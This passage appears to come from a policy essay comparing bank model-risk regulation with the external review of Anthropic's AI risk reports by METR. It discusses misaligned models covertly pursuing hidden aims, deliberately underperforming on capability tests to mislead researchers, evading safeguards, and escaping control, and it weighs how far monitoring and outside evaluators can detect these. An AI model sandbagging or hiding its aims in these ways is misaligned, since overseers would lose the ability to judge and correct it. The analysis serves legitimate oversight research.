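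But a bank can misjudge consequences too. If the loan committee can't tell a good memo from a bad one and always follows the recommendation, the memo-writing model is in effect making the loans, even though it only produces internal drafts and so resembles the safer of the OCC's two examples. A model may also be able to do more than its formal permissions allow. In the incidents of summer 2026, testers believed that the Claude models had no internet access, so the consequences of misbehaviour looked close to zero.

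Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the framework creates no enforceable requirements. The factors a bank may consider when rating a system's risk include explainability and whether a decision can be reversed, so opacity can still raise the rating. The framework also suggests monitoring both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm.

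British and Canadian supervisors put more weight on understanding. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks*, in force in Britain since May 2024, treat a lack of explainability as adding to a model's complexity. Opacity can therefore move a model into a higher risk class, as it can under the OCC's framework. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, banks should also understand a model's merits and limitations and explain them to its users. The principles do let a bank respond to a model's weaknesses by restricting its use or adjusting its outputs.

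Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published the final version of E-23, its guideline on model risk, in September 2025. The guideline takes effect on 1 May 2027, applies to insurers as well as banks, and counts AI methods as models. The 2023 draft went further than the other guidance that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues compared, by expecting validators to make sure that the people concerned could understand a model. Neither the Canadian nor the British text exempts generative AI, as the American SR 26-2 does. A bank operating in all three countries could have to explain its memo-writing model in Canada and the UK, while its American examiners mainly ask what the model is allowed to do.

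### When safety depends on what a model cannot do

AI developers can also argue that damage will be limited because the model isn't capable of causing much. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR relied on this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

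We can write the chance of a catastrophe as a product:

risk = P(model has dangerous aims) × P(it is capable of causing a catastrophe) × P(safeguards fail)

Suppose the three probabilities are 10 per cent, 0.1 per cent and 50 per cent. The risk is then 0.005 per cent. If a later model has a 10 per cent chance of being capable enough and the other two probabilities stay the same, the risk becomes 0.5 per cent, a hundred times higher, even though the developer's alignment work is as good as before. In practice the third probability would probably rise too, because a more capable model is better at getting round safeguards.

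Capability is also the easiest of the three terms to measure. Evan Hubinger points out that a model can't easily hide a skill while testers train it to use that skill, but there is no equally reliable test for dangerous aims. As models improve, developers lose the argument that a model isn't capable of doing harm, which is the argument they have the best evidence for.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 was low. The reviewers thought the model could in theory pursue misaligned aims by a sort of instinct, without writing anything that revealed them. They considered this unlikely, partly because of experience with earlier models and partly because Opus 4 was not very capable. Anthropic's first argument at the time was that Opus 4 often failed at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes.

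Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) begins its case with a narrower claim, that the company's models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities". It lists as a limitation that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

The evidence from November suggests that this argument will not hold for long. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that can speed up AI research.

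A conclusion of this kind should therefore come with a limit, such as the level of ability at which it no longer holds. Developers would then have to repeat the capability tests for each new model and guard against models that do badly on purpose. Anthropic argued that a misaligned model would rarely benefit from pretending to be weak, because people would give it less to do. METR disagreed in 2025, replying that such a model might gain by misleading researchers about longer-term trends while it waited for a better opportunity.

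### What can outside reviewers see?

The October 2026 review had another weakness. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as "relatively lightweight" and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but redacted nothing. Still, examples that appeared only in the internal version led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

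METR had seen more on earlier occasions. In 2025 Anthropic gave it the unredacted report, an internal team's criticism of that report and sample data from alignment tests, and key employees answered its questions. METR raised six significant issues and 17 minor ones in an early draft of its review. It raised three significant issues and nine minor ones in the final version, partly because Anthropic had revised its report in response, which is the sort of influence that effective challenge requires. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerns Claude Opus 4.6, also drew on an unredacted report and other materials.

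Access has since widened. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun to give a METR team access like that of its own employees. It says evaluators need expertise, including an understanding of how tests can go wrong, and independence, which rules out owning shares in the company they evaluate. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six evaluators have company equipment and desks, and Anthropic can still require them to remove some sensitive findings.

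Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared the arrangement to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies (which METR itself discloses), and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The last objection is the most serious, because bank supervisors have legal powers and don't need the bank's permission to enter. Anthropic's changes to its 2025 report show that METR can have influence without such powers, but only as long as Anthropic chooses to listen.

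Cotra (2026) raises a different problem in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. No settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so evaluators have to make difficult scientific judgments that outsiders can't assess. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. This would also expose evaluators who are too friendly to the companies that give them access.

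In the November assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the redactions and describe their importance, but readers have to trust its interpretation of the evidence. Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were as unsure as METR's about what it showed overall.
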